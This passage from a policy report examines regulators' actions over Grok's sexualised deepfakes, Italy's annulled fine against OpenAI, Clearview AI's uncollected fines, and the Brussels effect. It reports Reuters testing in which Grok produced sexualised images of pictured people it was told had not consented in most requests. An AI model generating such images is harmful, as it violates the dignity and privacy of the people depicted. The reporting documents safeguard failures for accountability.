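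This is the best evidence that the restrictions of 8 January worked, since xAI was only then extending them to its private chatbots. But AI Forensics measured a share of images rather than their number, and it studied Grok's public posts. The new charge for using @Grok probably also reduced the total number of images.

In March, X told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner pointed out that X had not revealed the original total. If that total was anywhere near the outside estimates, half of it would still be enormous. X also said it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, where it has about 8.8 million daily users. User reports probably catch only a small part of the problem, particularly when the person in the picture doesn't know it exists. xAI had no reliable way to count such images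 on standalone Grok.

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok's private chatbot by uploading clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexualised versions and told Grok that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. With so few requests, the difference could easily be due to chance.

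The reporters chose their requests to test the safeguards, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. But they show that the safeguards xAI extended to its private chatbots on 14 January often failed. The flood of sexualised images in public had largely stopped by late January, but a user could still make one of a colleague in private.

### What made xAI act

The 61 authorities' joint statement did not cause the January restrictions, because it came almost six weeks after the second set. The Canadian, Irish and British privacy investigations and the European Commission's formal case also came too late to have caused them. Before 14 January, the main step by a privacy regulator was a request from the UK Information Commissioner's Office for X and xAI to explain their safeguards.

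Other officials had acted before xAI first restricted @Grok. Ofcom had demanded an explanation three days earlier, and its deadline was the day after the restriction. India had sent its notice, and the European Commission had publicly called the images illegal. A company that expects a formal investigation has a reason to act before it starts, so the late dates of the formal cases don't rule out an effect from regulators in general.

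X and xAI also had reasons besides regulatory pressure to act. They had started their crisis procedure on 28 December, before any regulator is known to have contacted them, and press coverage was very negative. Limiting @Grok's images to subscribers might also have earned xAI some money. It is impossible to tell from the dates alone how much these motives mattered compared with fear of regulators.

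The restrictions of 14 January look more like a response to official pressure. In the previous six days, two countries had blocked Grok, and Ofcom had opened a formal investigation that could end in a court order to block X in Britain. Three American senators had also asked Apple and Google to enforce their app-store rules. Losing its place in the app stores would probably have hurt X more than losing its users in Indonesia. But xAI was extending measures it had already applied to @Grok, and might simply have needed six more days.

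Internal messages that could settle this probably exist. They would show when engineers began work on each restriction and which threats their managers discussed. The European Commission has ordered X to keep its Grok records until the end of 2026, so the Commission could publish an account of these decisions if it reaches a finding.

The blocks achieved less than they appeared to. The Philippines acted after xAI had introduced its main restrictions. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines all restored access after the company gave them assurances. Malaysia had said Grok would stay restricted "until effective safeguards are implemented", but it restored access a few days before Reuters got sexualised images from Grok in response to most of its requests. Indonesia restored access a few days after Reuters got those images. None of the three governments appears to have published tests showing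 that the safeguards worked.

Many authorities put pressure on xAI at the same time in early January, and this may well have made it act sooner. But they were mostly communications regulators, ministries and politicians acting separately. The network of privacy regulators played little part in this pressure.

### Why privacy regulators still mattered

Communications and online-safety regulators acted faster partly because the images fell within their usual work. Ofcom's job is to make platforms deal with illegal content, and Indonesia's ministry can order internet providers to block a service. A privacy regulator starts from a less obvious question, whether a company had the right to use someone's photograph in this way.

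Privacy law can reach further than online safety law because it can apply to images that a standalone chatbot produces. Ofcom could investigate images that people shared on X, but it could not investigate standalone Grok for producing illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of one-to-one use of a chatbot. The European Commission's case is similarly limited because it concerns Grok's deployment on X.

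The British and Canadian privacy regulators could investigate xAI as well as X, because a company uses personal data whether or not anyone publishes the result. The Canadian commissioner treated a sexualised fake as a person's information because it appears to be about them, even though it is false. The opposite decision might have blocked this approach.

By late January, the remaining problem was mostly in the private chatbots, where the privacy regulators had authority and Ofcom did not. The privacy regulators were too slow to handle the emergency, but they were better placed to deal with what was left.

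### The statement by 61 authorities

The Global Privacy Assembly's enforcement working group coordinated the February statement. The full text and list of signatories are in *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), on the website of Jersey's privacy regulator, JOIC. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, called the statement the "united position of 61 authorities" in *International Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Statement on Privacy Risks* (2026).

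The signatories set out four expectations for any organisation that develops or uses AI image generators:

- It should build strong safeguards against the misuse of personal information and against intimate images that people have not consented to, especially where children are involved.
- It should be open about what its system can do, what uses it allows and what happens to people who misuse it.
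- It should give people an easy way to have harmful images removed, and respond quickly.
- It should add extra protection for children, and explain the risks to them, their parents and their teachers in suitable language.

The regulators mentioned image generators "integrated into widely accessible social media platforms" but did not name X, xAI or Grok. They set no deadline and did not ask any company to reply. The signatories of the 2023 scraping statement, by contrast, sent it to particular companies and asked for answers. The 2026 signatories also said they aimed to share information about their approaches, as far as their laws allowed.

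The 61 signatories represented fewer than 61 countries, because about a dozen cover only part of a country, such as Alberta, Catalonia or Dubai, and two are EU bodies. Still, most of the privacy regulators that had taken serious action over AI signed, including those of Ireland, Britain, France, Italy, Brazil and South Korea.

No American authority signed, even though X and xAI are American and two American agencies have votes in the Global Privacy Assembly. This is roughly what one would expect from Verdier's argument about national interests, but there may be other reasons, such as legal limits on what an agency can endorse. Nobody signed for Indonesia or Malaysia, the first two countries to block Grok, which is another sign of how separately the two kinds of regulator worked.

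It is hard to find a change at xAI that the statement caused. In March 2026, only weeks after the statement, X updated its privacy impact assessment, a document that sets out a product's privacy risks, to cover Grok Imagine. But regulators in Canada, Britain and Ireland had opened their own investigations by then, and those are a better explanation for the update than a statement that did not mention the company.

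The statement may have been more useful to small authorities. The regulators in Burkina Faso and Jersey are unlikely to investigate xAI on their own, but they can now cite an agreed position when they talk to any company that offers an image generator. xAI's competitors may also have taken the statement as a warning, although nobody seems to have checked whether any of them changed a product in response.

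### Canada's findings in June

The Canadian commissioner published his findings on 11 June 2026, less than five months after opening the case. Unlike in the ChatGPT case, the federal office worked alone and relied on the companies' written answers and public information. It reported no laboratory tests of its own, so it finished quickly but had less evidence of how well the safeguards worked.

X and xAI argued that users were responsible, because the person who typed a request was the one using the personal information. Like OpenAI, they relied on the exemption for personal purposes. The commissioner again rejected this argument, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. He found that they needed the express consent of the people in the pictures and had no process for getting it.

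He accepted that offering an image editor was a legitimate business purpose, but not that offering one that could make sexualised images of people without their consent was. He acknowledged that checking consent might be impractical on a large social network. But because the companies had chosen to release the tool there, they had to prevent the harm in some other way.

The commissioner found that before the launch, xAI had recognised that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation, but rated the occasional production of sexualised fakes as a "low" risk. It had not considered that large numbers of users might do this at once. It also had not assessed @Grok separately, because it regarded the account as just another way to reach the same service. The commissioner pointed out that the private versions showed an image only to the user unless the user shared it, while @Grok posted it in a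 public conversation. The images spread so widely mainly because of this difference.

He also criticised the companies for responding slowly. They began their crisis procedure on 28 December but took eleven days to introduce the first technical restrictions.

After receiving the preliminary findings but before the final ones were published, the companies described further measures. xAI said it had improved its detection of requests to remove clothing and of images of children, stopped people without a paid subscription from making images and videos in the Imagine section of standalone Grok, and started searching social media for content that broke its rules. These changes match the commissioner's concerns, but they can't be attributed to Canada's investigation alone, because Britain, Ireland and the EU were investigating at the same time.

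The companies accepted most of his recommendations but refused the one that would have interrupted the product:

| What the commissioner recommended | Response from X and xAI |
| --- | --- |
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until they show that the safeguards are sufficient | Refused as unwarranted |
| Adopt a formal process for finding privacy risks in new image tools, within six months | Accepted, though they said they already had such processes |
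| Pay for a yearly independent audit of the safeguards in all three versions of Grok | Accepted |
| Document regular monitoring for sexualised fakes, within six months | Accepted |
| Report within three months on clearer warnings to users and better risk assessments | Accepted |

They also promised quarterly reports with statistics on whether the safeguards work. The independent audit is the most valuable commitment, because OpenAI's settlement with the Canadian offices relies mainly on OpenAI's own reports. An auditor with access to xAI's logs could measure how often the filters fail on real requests, which neither AI Forensics nor Reuters could do. The audit would be much less useful if the public never sees its results.

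The commissioner called the complaint well founded but, unlike the ChatGPT complaint, did not treat it as resolved. He concluded that X and xAI had shown that they had safeguards, but not that the safeguards worked. The companies had told him only that the new measures "will improve" detection. The six-month deadlines fall around mid-December 2026, and neither the companies nor the commissioner appears to have published an audit so far.

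### The inquiries still open

Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision by October, nine months after it opened its case, though it had gathered a lot of evidence. On 17 February it announced that researchers would test X and Grok on X using Ofcom's own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. It planned the tests for February and March. The results could be the best independent evidence on the safeguards, because Ofcom can combine them with records it has the legal power to demand from X.

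The investigation has already led to one clear change, though it had little to do with Grok. Ofcom found that accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults could still see some pornography behind X's age checks, but only under specific conditions. X fixed the problem immediately when Ofcom raised it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026).

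On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including the intimate images and child abuse material that had prompted the case. It set aside the questions about children's access to harmful content without making any finding on them. It plans another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

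Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, was more positive six days later. He told a parliamentary committee that there were "good early examples" of companies changing their behaviour and mentioned X, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). X had changed, but it made its main restrictions on Grok within two days of the start of Ofcom's formal investigation. Cheshire may also have been thinking of X's handling of hate and terror content. X had just sent Ofcom its first quarterly report on this, which showed faster reviews of users' reports, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. Ofcom was still worried about how well X removed illegal hate and terror posts.

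The European Commission's case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle wrote about it. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission says it is examining whether X did this properly for Grok and whether X sent it a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the network.

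Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports to the Commission. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item". The Canadian commissioner, working with different documents under a different law, found much the same fault in xAI's assessment. These similar findings make it more likely that the companies' risk assessments were poor in general, rather than missing a single detail.

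An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people also took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that another law will help when the Commission has yet to enforce the existing one. That concern is fair, but a ban on a particular kind of tool may be easier to enforce than a general duty to manage risk, because a regulator can test whether a tool does what the law bans.

The two remaining privacy inquiries have produced the least public information. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office is investigating X and xAI, while Ireland's Data Protection Commission is investigating X's Irish company under the GDPR. Neither regulator appears to have published a decision. The Irish inquiry could matter most, because the Irish commission is X's lead authority under the GDPR and can fine the company or order it to change how it uses data across the EU.

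### The Global Privacy Assembly in November

The privacy regulators next met as a full group in Brussels, from 16 to 19 November 2026. They discussed deepfakes, children's safety and smart glasses, according to Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026). Guernsey's regulator, which had just joined the assembly's executive committee, led a panel on how regulators can be effective in the age of AI.

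Besides the resolution on agentic AI, members adopted one on AI in education. According to CNIL, they also adopted texts on privacy-enhancing technologies, on data protection in the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing, and on sharing best practice. CNIL lists no text on AI-generated imagery, so the assembly does not seem to have turned the February statement into a resolution of all its members.

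The education resolution has eleven principles for schools and their technology suppliers, such as assessing privacy risks and making the most private settings the default. It also has six commitments, in which the regulators promised to publicise the principles, write further guidance and share what they learn. A school could use the principles when negotiating with an AI software supplier, but they create no new rules that the supplier must follow.

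## What happens when companies refuse or go to court

X and xAI refused to suspend their image generator in Canada but accepted the commissioner's other recommendations. OpenAI and Clearview AI have resisted regulators harder. OpenAI challenged a €15 million Italian fine in court and won. Clearview, which sells face searches mainly to police forces, has ignored some regulators and fought others in court since 2020.

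### What Italy accused OpenAI of

The Garante let ChatGPT return to Italy in April 2023 but went on investigating. It issued its fine on 2 November 2024, in *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Chiara describes five breaches:

- OpenAI emailed the 440 Italian users affected by the March 2023 data leak but did not notify the Garante. It had told Ireland's regulator within the three-day deadline and assumed that the Irish would pass the news on. The Garante replied that OpenAI had no lead authority at the time, so it should have notified every authority whose residents the leak affected.
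- OpenAI could not prove that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.
- Its privacy policy was only in English, and new users could not read it before entering their details. It did not tell anyone that OpenAI trained models on personal data from the web.
- The terms of use allowed teenagers aged 13 and over to join with a parent's consent, but OpenAI did not check anyone's age.
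- OpenAI's information campaign in 2023 had not met the Garante's conditions.

The fine came to 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, the first time it had used that sanction.

The Cross-Border Data Forum essay called the findings "difficult to contest on the merits" because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in Europe without meeting some basic requirements. But it questioned the size of the fine, which was almost as large as the €20 million Italy had imposed on Clearview for mass biometric surveillance.

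### How an Irish office took the case away from Italy

OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak and six days before the Italian ban. The Garante had not yet opened its case, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have founded the subsidiary to escape it. EU law requires an establishment with real activity, so founding the company did not by itself bring OpenAI under the one-stop-shop. The Irish commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante began formal proceedings.

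The Garante continued anyway. It regarded the five breaches as finished before February 2024, so it believed it still had the legal authority to rule on them. It sent Ireland only the matters it considered unfinished, such as ChatGPT's false statements about people.

OpenAI raised ten objections in court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a financial guarantee for the full €15 million, which it did in May. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision. The reasoning became public on 28 May.

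The judge, Damiana Colla, started from a gap in the GDPR, which puts the lead authority in charge of cross-border cases but has no explicit rule for a company that acquires its main establishment halfway through a case. She filled the gap with a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion requested by the French and Swedish authorities. Under that opinion, a company that creates a main establishment in the EEA during a case benefits from the one-stop-shop, and the authority handling the case must transfer it to the new lead authority. Competence becomes fixed only when an authority adopts a final decision.

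The Garante lawfully opened its proceedings against OpenAI in January 2024 but had not reached a final decision by 15 February. Under this rule, it should therefore have sent the whole file to Dublin immediately, and the decision it adopted nine months later was unlawful.

The Garante's main defence was that the opinion covered only continuing breaches. The Board had written that the question arose "mainly" with such breaches. Colla read "mainly" as describing the usual case, since a company is more likely to move during a long breach than a short one. She added that lawyers often disagree about whether a breach has ended, so on the Garante's reading a company could not be sure who its regulator was. A court would also have to examine the breach itself before it could decide whether the right authority had investigated it.

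She also pointed out that other European authorities with open cases against OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, treats this as the most telling fact in the judgment. The transfers are good evidence of how regulators understood the rule, but the regulators may simply have been glad to hand over a difficult case.

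Colla's reasoning is weaker where she relies on two earlier rulings by Italy's supreme court. In those rulings, the Garante's power depended on a company or permanent organisation in Italy, and she noted that OpenAI had neither. But OpenAI had no Italian presence in January 2024 either, and she accepted that the Garante could lawfully open its case then.

National regulators can still act in an emergency after the judgment. Colla listed the exceptions to the lead authority's control, including urgent provisional measures, and found that none applied to a fine adopted after a long investigation. An authority could therefore still try to ban a company with an Irish office, as Italy did in March 2023, although it would need the Board's support to extend the ban beyond three months.

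### What the judgment left undecided

Colla accepted OpenAI's first objection and did not examine the other nine. She did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, whether it should have reported the leak to Italy, or whether €15 million was too much. She also left open OpenAI's argument that the Garante had not properly explained why the GDPR applied to the company from the day ChatGPT launched. She made each side pay its own costs because the legal questions were new.

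The most serious objection to the judgment is that it may have removed the Italian regulator without putting another in its place. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish commission to take up the charges, and writes that the case file "merely changes hands". Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that Ireland can do this. A lead authority gets its powers from a company's establishment in its country. The alleged breaches happened before OpenAI had a recognised establishment in Ireland, so it's unclear how Ireland could acquire power over them later.

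The data leak is the clearest example. OpenAI's deadline to report it passed before the company had founded its Irish subsidiary, let alone gained recognition for it. Any breach of that deadline was therefore complete when Ireland had no more responsibility for OpenAI than Italy did.

Christakis and Monga use DeepSeek, which denies that EU law applies to it, to show how far the problem could spread. About a dozen European authorities are each investigating the company separately. If DeepSeek opened a European office, gained recognition for it, and was fined by one of those authorities a month later, the fine would be invalid under the Rome court's reasoning. Every other pending case would have to move, possibly to an authority that could not punish what DeepSeek had done before it opened the office.

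The gap may be smaller than feared. Both the Board, in its opinion, and the Rome court assumed that the lead authority would continue the case. Like every national regulator, the Irish commission had authority from the start over how OpenAI treated people in its own country. But if it fined OpenAI for what the company did to Italians in early 2023, OpenAI could challenge its authority to do so too, and no court has settled the point. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice should. The Irish commission does not appear to have announced a decision on any of the Italian charges.

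A company can't easily avoid investigations by opening an office at the last minute. OpenAI waited almost eleven months for recognition after founding its Irish subsidiary, and it then had a permanent regulator with the power to fine it. Still, a company facing several investigations has good reason to open an office early and choose the country carefully.

### Whether an appeal or new EU rules could change the result

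A single judge at first instance issued the judgment. In June, PPC Land (2026), a news site about the advertising industry, noted that the Garante could appeal to the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's supreme court. No appeal seems to have become public. In late November 2026, the latest entry in the timeline of Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) was the annulment of 18 March, but this is weak evidence because a tracker can easily omit a court filing.

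The EU adopted new procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases in late 2025, and they apply from April 2027. They generally give a lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. They also standardize how authorities handle complaints and hear both sides.

These rules would probably not have saved the Italian fine. The deadlines apply to cases that a lead authority runs with its counterparts, and OpenAI had no lead authority for most of the Italian investigation. The court's test depended on which authority was competent on the day of the final decision, and a faster timetable doesn't change that test. The rules could help after a transfer by giving Ireland a deadline for dealing with the file, though this would be of little use if Ireland has no power over the earlier conduct.

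Under the court's test, the Garante would have had to finish before 15 February 2024, less than eleven months after the ban, to keep its case. That would have been very difficult, because it received OpenAI's last set of answers in November 2023. The judgment therefore gives regulators a reason to act quickly against a new company, even if they have to leave the harder charges for later.

### Clearview AI and two joint investigations

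Clearview collects pictures of people's faces from public websites such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube without asking for their consent. Its software turns each face into a set of numbers. When a police officer uploads a photograph of a suspect, the software finds faces with similar numbers and returns the pictures, with links to the pages they came from.

Two groups of regulators investigated the company in 2020. The four Canadian offices that later investigated ChatGPT began early that year, after press reports that Clearview was offering its service to Canadian clients. The British and Australian regulators opened a joint investigation in July, in which they shared evidence but made separate decisions.

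The Canadian regulators reported in February 2021 that Clearview had broken privacy law in all four jurisdictions. They recommended that it stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting facial images of people in Canada, and delete the ones it had. Clearview had already left the Canadian market in July 2020, during the investigation. It rejected the other two recommendations, saying that they were unjustified and that it could not carry them out.

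British Columbia's commissioner then asked about a case in Illinois, where Clearview had agreed to take steps to stop collecting residents' faces and to block searches of those it already had. Clearview replied that it could not do something similar for British Columbia but did not explain why, according to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). In December 2021 the commissioner ordered Clearview to stay out of the province's market and to make "best efforts" to stop collecting residents' faces and delete those it had. Alberta and Quebec issued similar orders.

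At about the same time, Australia's regulator ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and, within 90 days, to destroy those it had. Clearview challenged the order, and in 2023 a tribunal agreed with the regulator that Australian law applied and that Clearview had broken it. Clearview then dropped its challenge. In August 2024 the regulator announced that it would not spend more resources on the company, although there was no public proof that Clearview had deleted anything.

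### Why leaving Canada did not end the case

Clearview argued that British Columbia had no power over a company that had left. The appeal court rejected this in February 2026 because Clearview had marketed its service there until July 2020, and a company can't end a regulator's power over its past conduct by leaving. The court called the withdrawal temporary and thought its timing suggested that the investigation had caused it, so it found an order to stay away reasonable.

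The harder question was whether British Columbia could regulate what Clearview did after it left the province and had no clients there. Clearview said that its software collected faces regardless of location and picked up British Columbians' faces only incidentally. The judges instead concluded that access to the province was essential to Clearview, because its business depended on collecting faces from everywhere and it said that it could not exclude British Columbia.

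Clearview warned that a single photograph of one British Columbian would then be enough to bring a foreign company under provincial law. The court replied that this case involved billions of images, but it did not say where the limit lay. It also accepted that several regulators might pursue the same company. Overlapping regulation could be "a feature, not a flaw", it said, quoting an earlier Supreme Court ruling on securities fraud.

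The ruling matters to AI developers because they collect data from the web in much the same way as Clearview. British Columbia's law lets companies use some "publicly available" information without consent, and Clearview argued this should cover anything on a public website. The court upheld the commissioner's view that the exception covers publications such as newspapers and books but not social media. OpenAI, which also disputed Canadian jurisdiction, would now find it harder to defend training on British Columbians' old posts.

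An Alberta court had been less favourable to regulators on this point in 2025. The judge upheld Alberta's power over Clearview but, as the law firm Gowling WLG explains, found the province's exception for public information so narrow that it restricted the free expression protected by Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. That reasoning could help an AI company if a court considered its purpose more reasonable than Clearview's.

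### The British fine after four years

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice requiring it to stop collecting images of British residents' faces and delete those it had. Clearview no longer served British organisations by then, but its clients elsewhere still had access to the images.

A tribunal cancelled both measures in 2023. It accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people's behaviour, which normally brings a foreign company under the law, but held that the law did not cover services to foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal, a higher court, reversed that decision in October 2025.

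In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the Upper Tribunal interpreted "behavioural monitoring" broadly. A company can monitor people by automatically collecting, sorting and storing data that somebody may later use to profile them, even if no employee watches anyone. The law can also apply to a company whose data processing supports its clients' monitoring. Serving foreign governments did not exempt Clearview.

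Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three issues using the written argument of Privacy International, which is supporting the ICO:

1. Does Clearview itself monitor people's behaviour? If so, Privacy International says, the appeal must fail.
2. If only the clients do the monitoring, is Clearview's processing closely enough related to it?
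3. If it is, does the work still fall outside British law because the clients are foreign governments?

Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview denies its technology monitors behaviour and says an order to delete data could end its business. The second claim is less convincing because Clearview agreed to filter faces from Illinois, which suggests it can separate people by place, at least roughly. But a rough filter would miss many people, and the ICO might not accept that as compliance.

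The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Even if the ICO wins, it will not be able to collect the fine immediately, because the Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the first tribunal, which has never decided whether the fine and the notice were justified, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). More than six years after the investigation began, the parties are still arguing about whether British law applies.

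### Fines that nobody has collected

Privacy groups filed complaints against Clearview in several European countries in May 2021 (Euronews, *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview*, 2021). Clearview had no EU establishment, so each national authority could act without waiting for Ireland's regulator. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with the French order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

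Clearview's fines total about €96 million, more than six times the fine that Italy imposed on OpenAI and a court later annulled. There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. The company did not object to the Dutch decision in time, so it lost its right to appeal, yet the Dutch fine has had less practical effect on it than the threat of a ban had on OpenAI. The Czech journalist Vlačihová writes in *60 miliard tváří* that the Clearview case is a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR, and that the test is going badly.

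Fines against Clearview are hard to collect, mostly for legal reasons. A French or Dutch authority can seize money in its own country, but Clearview keeps none there. The authority would need help from an American court to reach the company's American bank accounts. Many American states have laws for recognising foreign money judgments, but these laws generally exclude fines and other penalties. Regulators can exchange evidence through their networks, but the networks have no power to collect their members' fines.

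Regulators and campaigners have tried to put pressure on Clearview's executives. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was considering whether the company's directors could be held personally liable. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, hoping that executives would face consequences if they travelled to Europe. Neither step is known to have led to a payment.

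Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers than with the company itself. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police about €250,000 in 2021 for using the service unlawfully, and Canada's federal commissioner found that the national police had also broken the law by using it. A police force has a budget and an office in the country, and can't ignore its own regulator. These cases probably did more to keep Clearview out of national markets than the fines against the company did, but they didn't remove the faces already in its database.

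Collection is also slow when a company has plenty of money in Europe. By September 2025, Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies, according to a noyb figure reported by PPC Land. Most of the rest was under appeal. Unlike Clearview, a company such as Meta has Irish assets and would have to pay if it lost.

Companies sometimes win those appeals without showing that they obeyed the law. In March 2026, within a week of the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. PPC Land reported that the court agreed Amazon had broken the GDPR but found that the regulator had not considered whether the company was negligent, a step EU case law requires.

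### Whether Clearview deleted anything

There is no good public evidence that Clearview has deleted its images of any one country's people because a regulator told it to. According to the British Columbia judgment, Clearview had over three billion images by 2017 and 30 billion by 2023. It has removed some individuals' data after they complained, but this is far less than the orders required.

In the British Columbia case, the commissioner asked Clearview to delete photographs and the numerical descriptions made from them. No order covered the face-matching software, so Clearview could have complied in full and kept it. The FTC's order against Everalbum did cover the company's models, but both the company and the regulator were American.

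| Who acted | What they ordered or obtained | Money collected | What the company changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy, against OpenAI | €15 million and a media campaign, both annulled | None | Nothing because of the fine; its changes in 2023 followed the ban |
| British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec, against Clearview | Orders to stay out of the market, stop collecting and delete | No fine imposed | Left Canada in July 2020 but went on collecting |
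| Australia, against Clearview | Order to stop collecting and delete | No fine imposed | No confirmed deletion |
| Britain, against Clearview | £7.5 million and an order to stop collecting and delete | None known; appeal pending | No confirmed deletion; it had already stopped serving British clients |
| Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands, against Clearview | About €96 million, with orders to stop | None known | No confirmed deletion |
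| People suing Clearview in Illinois | Steps to exclude residents' faces | Group settlement annulled | Agreed to stop collecting the faces and to block searches of them |

### Companies with something to lose

Comparing Clearview's behaviour in different places is more informative than comparing it with OpenAI, because the two companies differ in so many ways. Clearview agreed to try to exclude Illinois residents, but later told British Columbia that it could not exclude that province's residents. The technical problem was similar, but Illinois residents could sue Clearview in American courts, which have power over its bank accounts and staff. In 2022, Clearview settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States.

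Even American courts can't get much money from a company that has little. Clearview settled a large group of privacy claims by offering the claimants a share in the company's future value instead of cash. A federal appeals court threw out the deal in July 2026. It called the benefits "meager" and held that someone representing the nationwide group should have agreed to them first, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. Bilyk (2026) reported in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say* that the judges also thought the deal served largely to give the lawyers a chance of a big payment later.

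OpenAI had much more at stake in Europe than Clearview did. It wanted to keep its Italian users, so it met most of the Garante's conditions within a month of the ban. It also provided a €15 million guarantee so it could contest the fine without paying it first. Clearview had no Italian business to protect, so it had no comparable reason to deal with the court or the regulator.

Opening an Irish office helped OpenAI in its dispute with Italy's data protection regulator, but it also made the company easier to regulate in the long run. Ireland's Data Protection Commission now has a local subsidiary to regulate and can act for the whole EU. Whether this protects Europeans better depends on how willing the commission is to use that power.

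An AI company may have many users in a country but no office, staff or bank account there, as DeepSeek did in Italy. A regulator can threaten the company's access to those users only if app stores or internet providers cooperate. If the company earns little from those users, it may decide that leaving is cheaper than complying. The regulator's best remaining option is then to pursue local businesses and public bodies that use the company's product, as Sweden's regulator did with the police.

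## Whether the changes spread across companies and countries

A regulator can investigate only a few companies at a time. It would have much more influence if a company that changed its product for one country made the same change everywhere, or if competitors copied the change before anyone investigated them.

### The Brussels effect

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford described how one jurisdiction's rules can spread. Companies want to sell to Europeans, so they follow EU rules in Europe. Many then follow the same rules elsewhere, because running one version of a product costs less than running two.

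In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford gave five conditions for this to happen:

1. The jurisdiction has a large consumer market that companies can't afford to leave.
2. It has institutions capable of turning the size of that market into effective regulation.
3. Its politicians want strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, but investors can move their money to a country with looser laws.
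5. Companies find it difficult or unprofitable to treat each market differently. Bradford calls this "non-divisibility".

Bradford thinks non-divisibility is the main reason some EU rules spread and others don't. Sometimes the law causes it, since two global companies can't merge in some countries and stay separate in others. It can also come from technology, economies of scale or a company's wish to have one reputation worldwide. She gave privacy as an example of technical non-divisibility. The GDPR requires companies to build privacy into their products, so she expected them to design for a single standard, with the EU determining the default settings.

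Other governments may also copy EU laws, which Bradford calls the "de jure" Brussels effect. Brazil's data protection law, for instance, closely follows the GDPR.

If Bradford is right, one strict regulator with a large market could change a product worldwide without persuading any other government, and networks of regulators matter less than their members think.

### Global and regional changes to AI products

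The EU meets two of Bradford's conditions because its market is large enough and its consumers won't move elsewhere. It meets the others less well. Its regulators are short of staff, and a court overturned their only fine over the launch of ChatGPT. They also let companies train on personal data without consent if the safeguards are good enough, which is a fairly lenient rule to export.

Companies have been able to vary their AI practices by country more easily than Bradford expected for privacy in general. LinkedIn suspended AI training on British members' data after the UK regulator raised concerns, according to Pinsent Masons' *Data protection interventions put Europe at AI crossroads*. It also paused training on data from Hong Kong, which has about 7.5 million people, after the regulator there intervened, according to PPC Land's *GDPR's AI training legal battle* (2026). If a company can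 exclude a market that small from training, it can probably exclude any country whose users it can identify.

| Change | Where it applied |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT setting that keeps chats out of training | Worldwide |
| OpenAI's filter for personal details in training data | Worldwide, because people everywhere use the same models |
| OpenAI's dedicated European privacy policy | EEA |
| Meta's eleven-month pause in training on public posts | EU and EEA |
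| X's promise not to use three months of posts | EU and EEA |
| LinkedIn's suspensions of training on members' data | Britain and Hong Kong, separately |
| Meta's shorter objection process, with three clicks instead of eight | Brazil |

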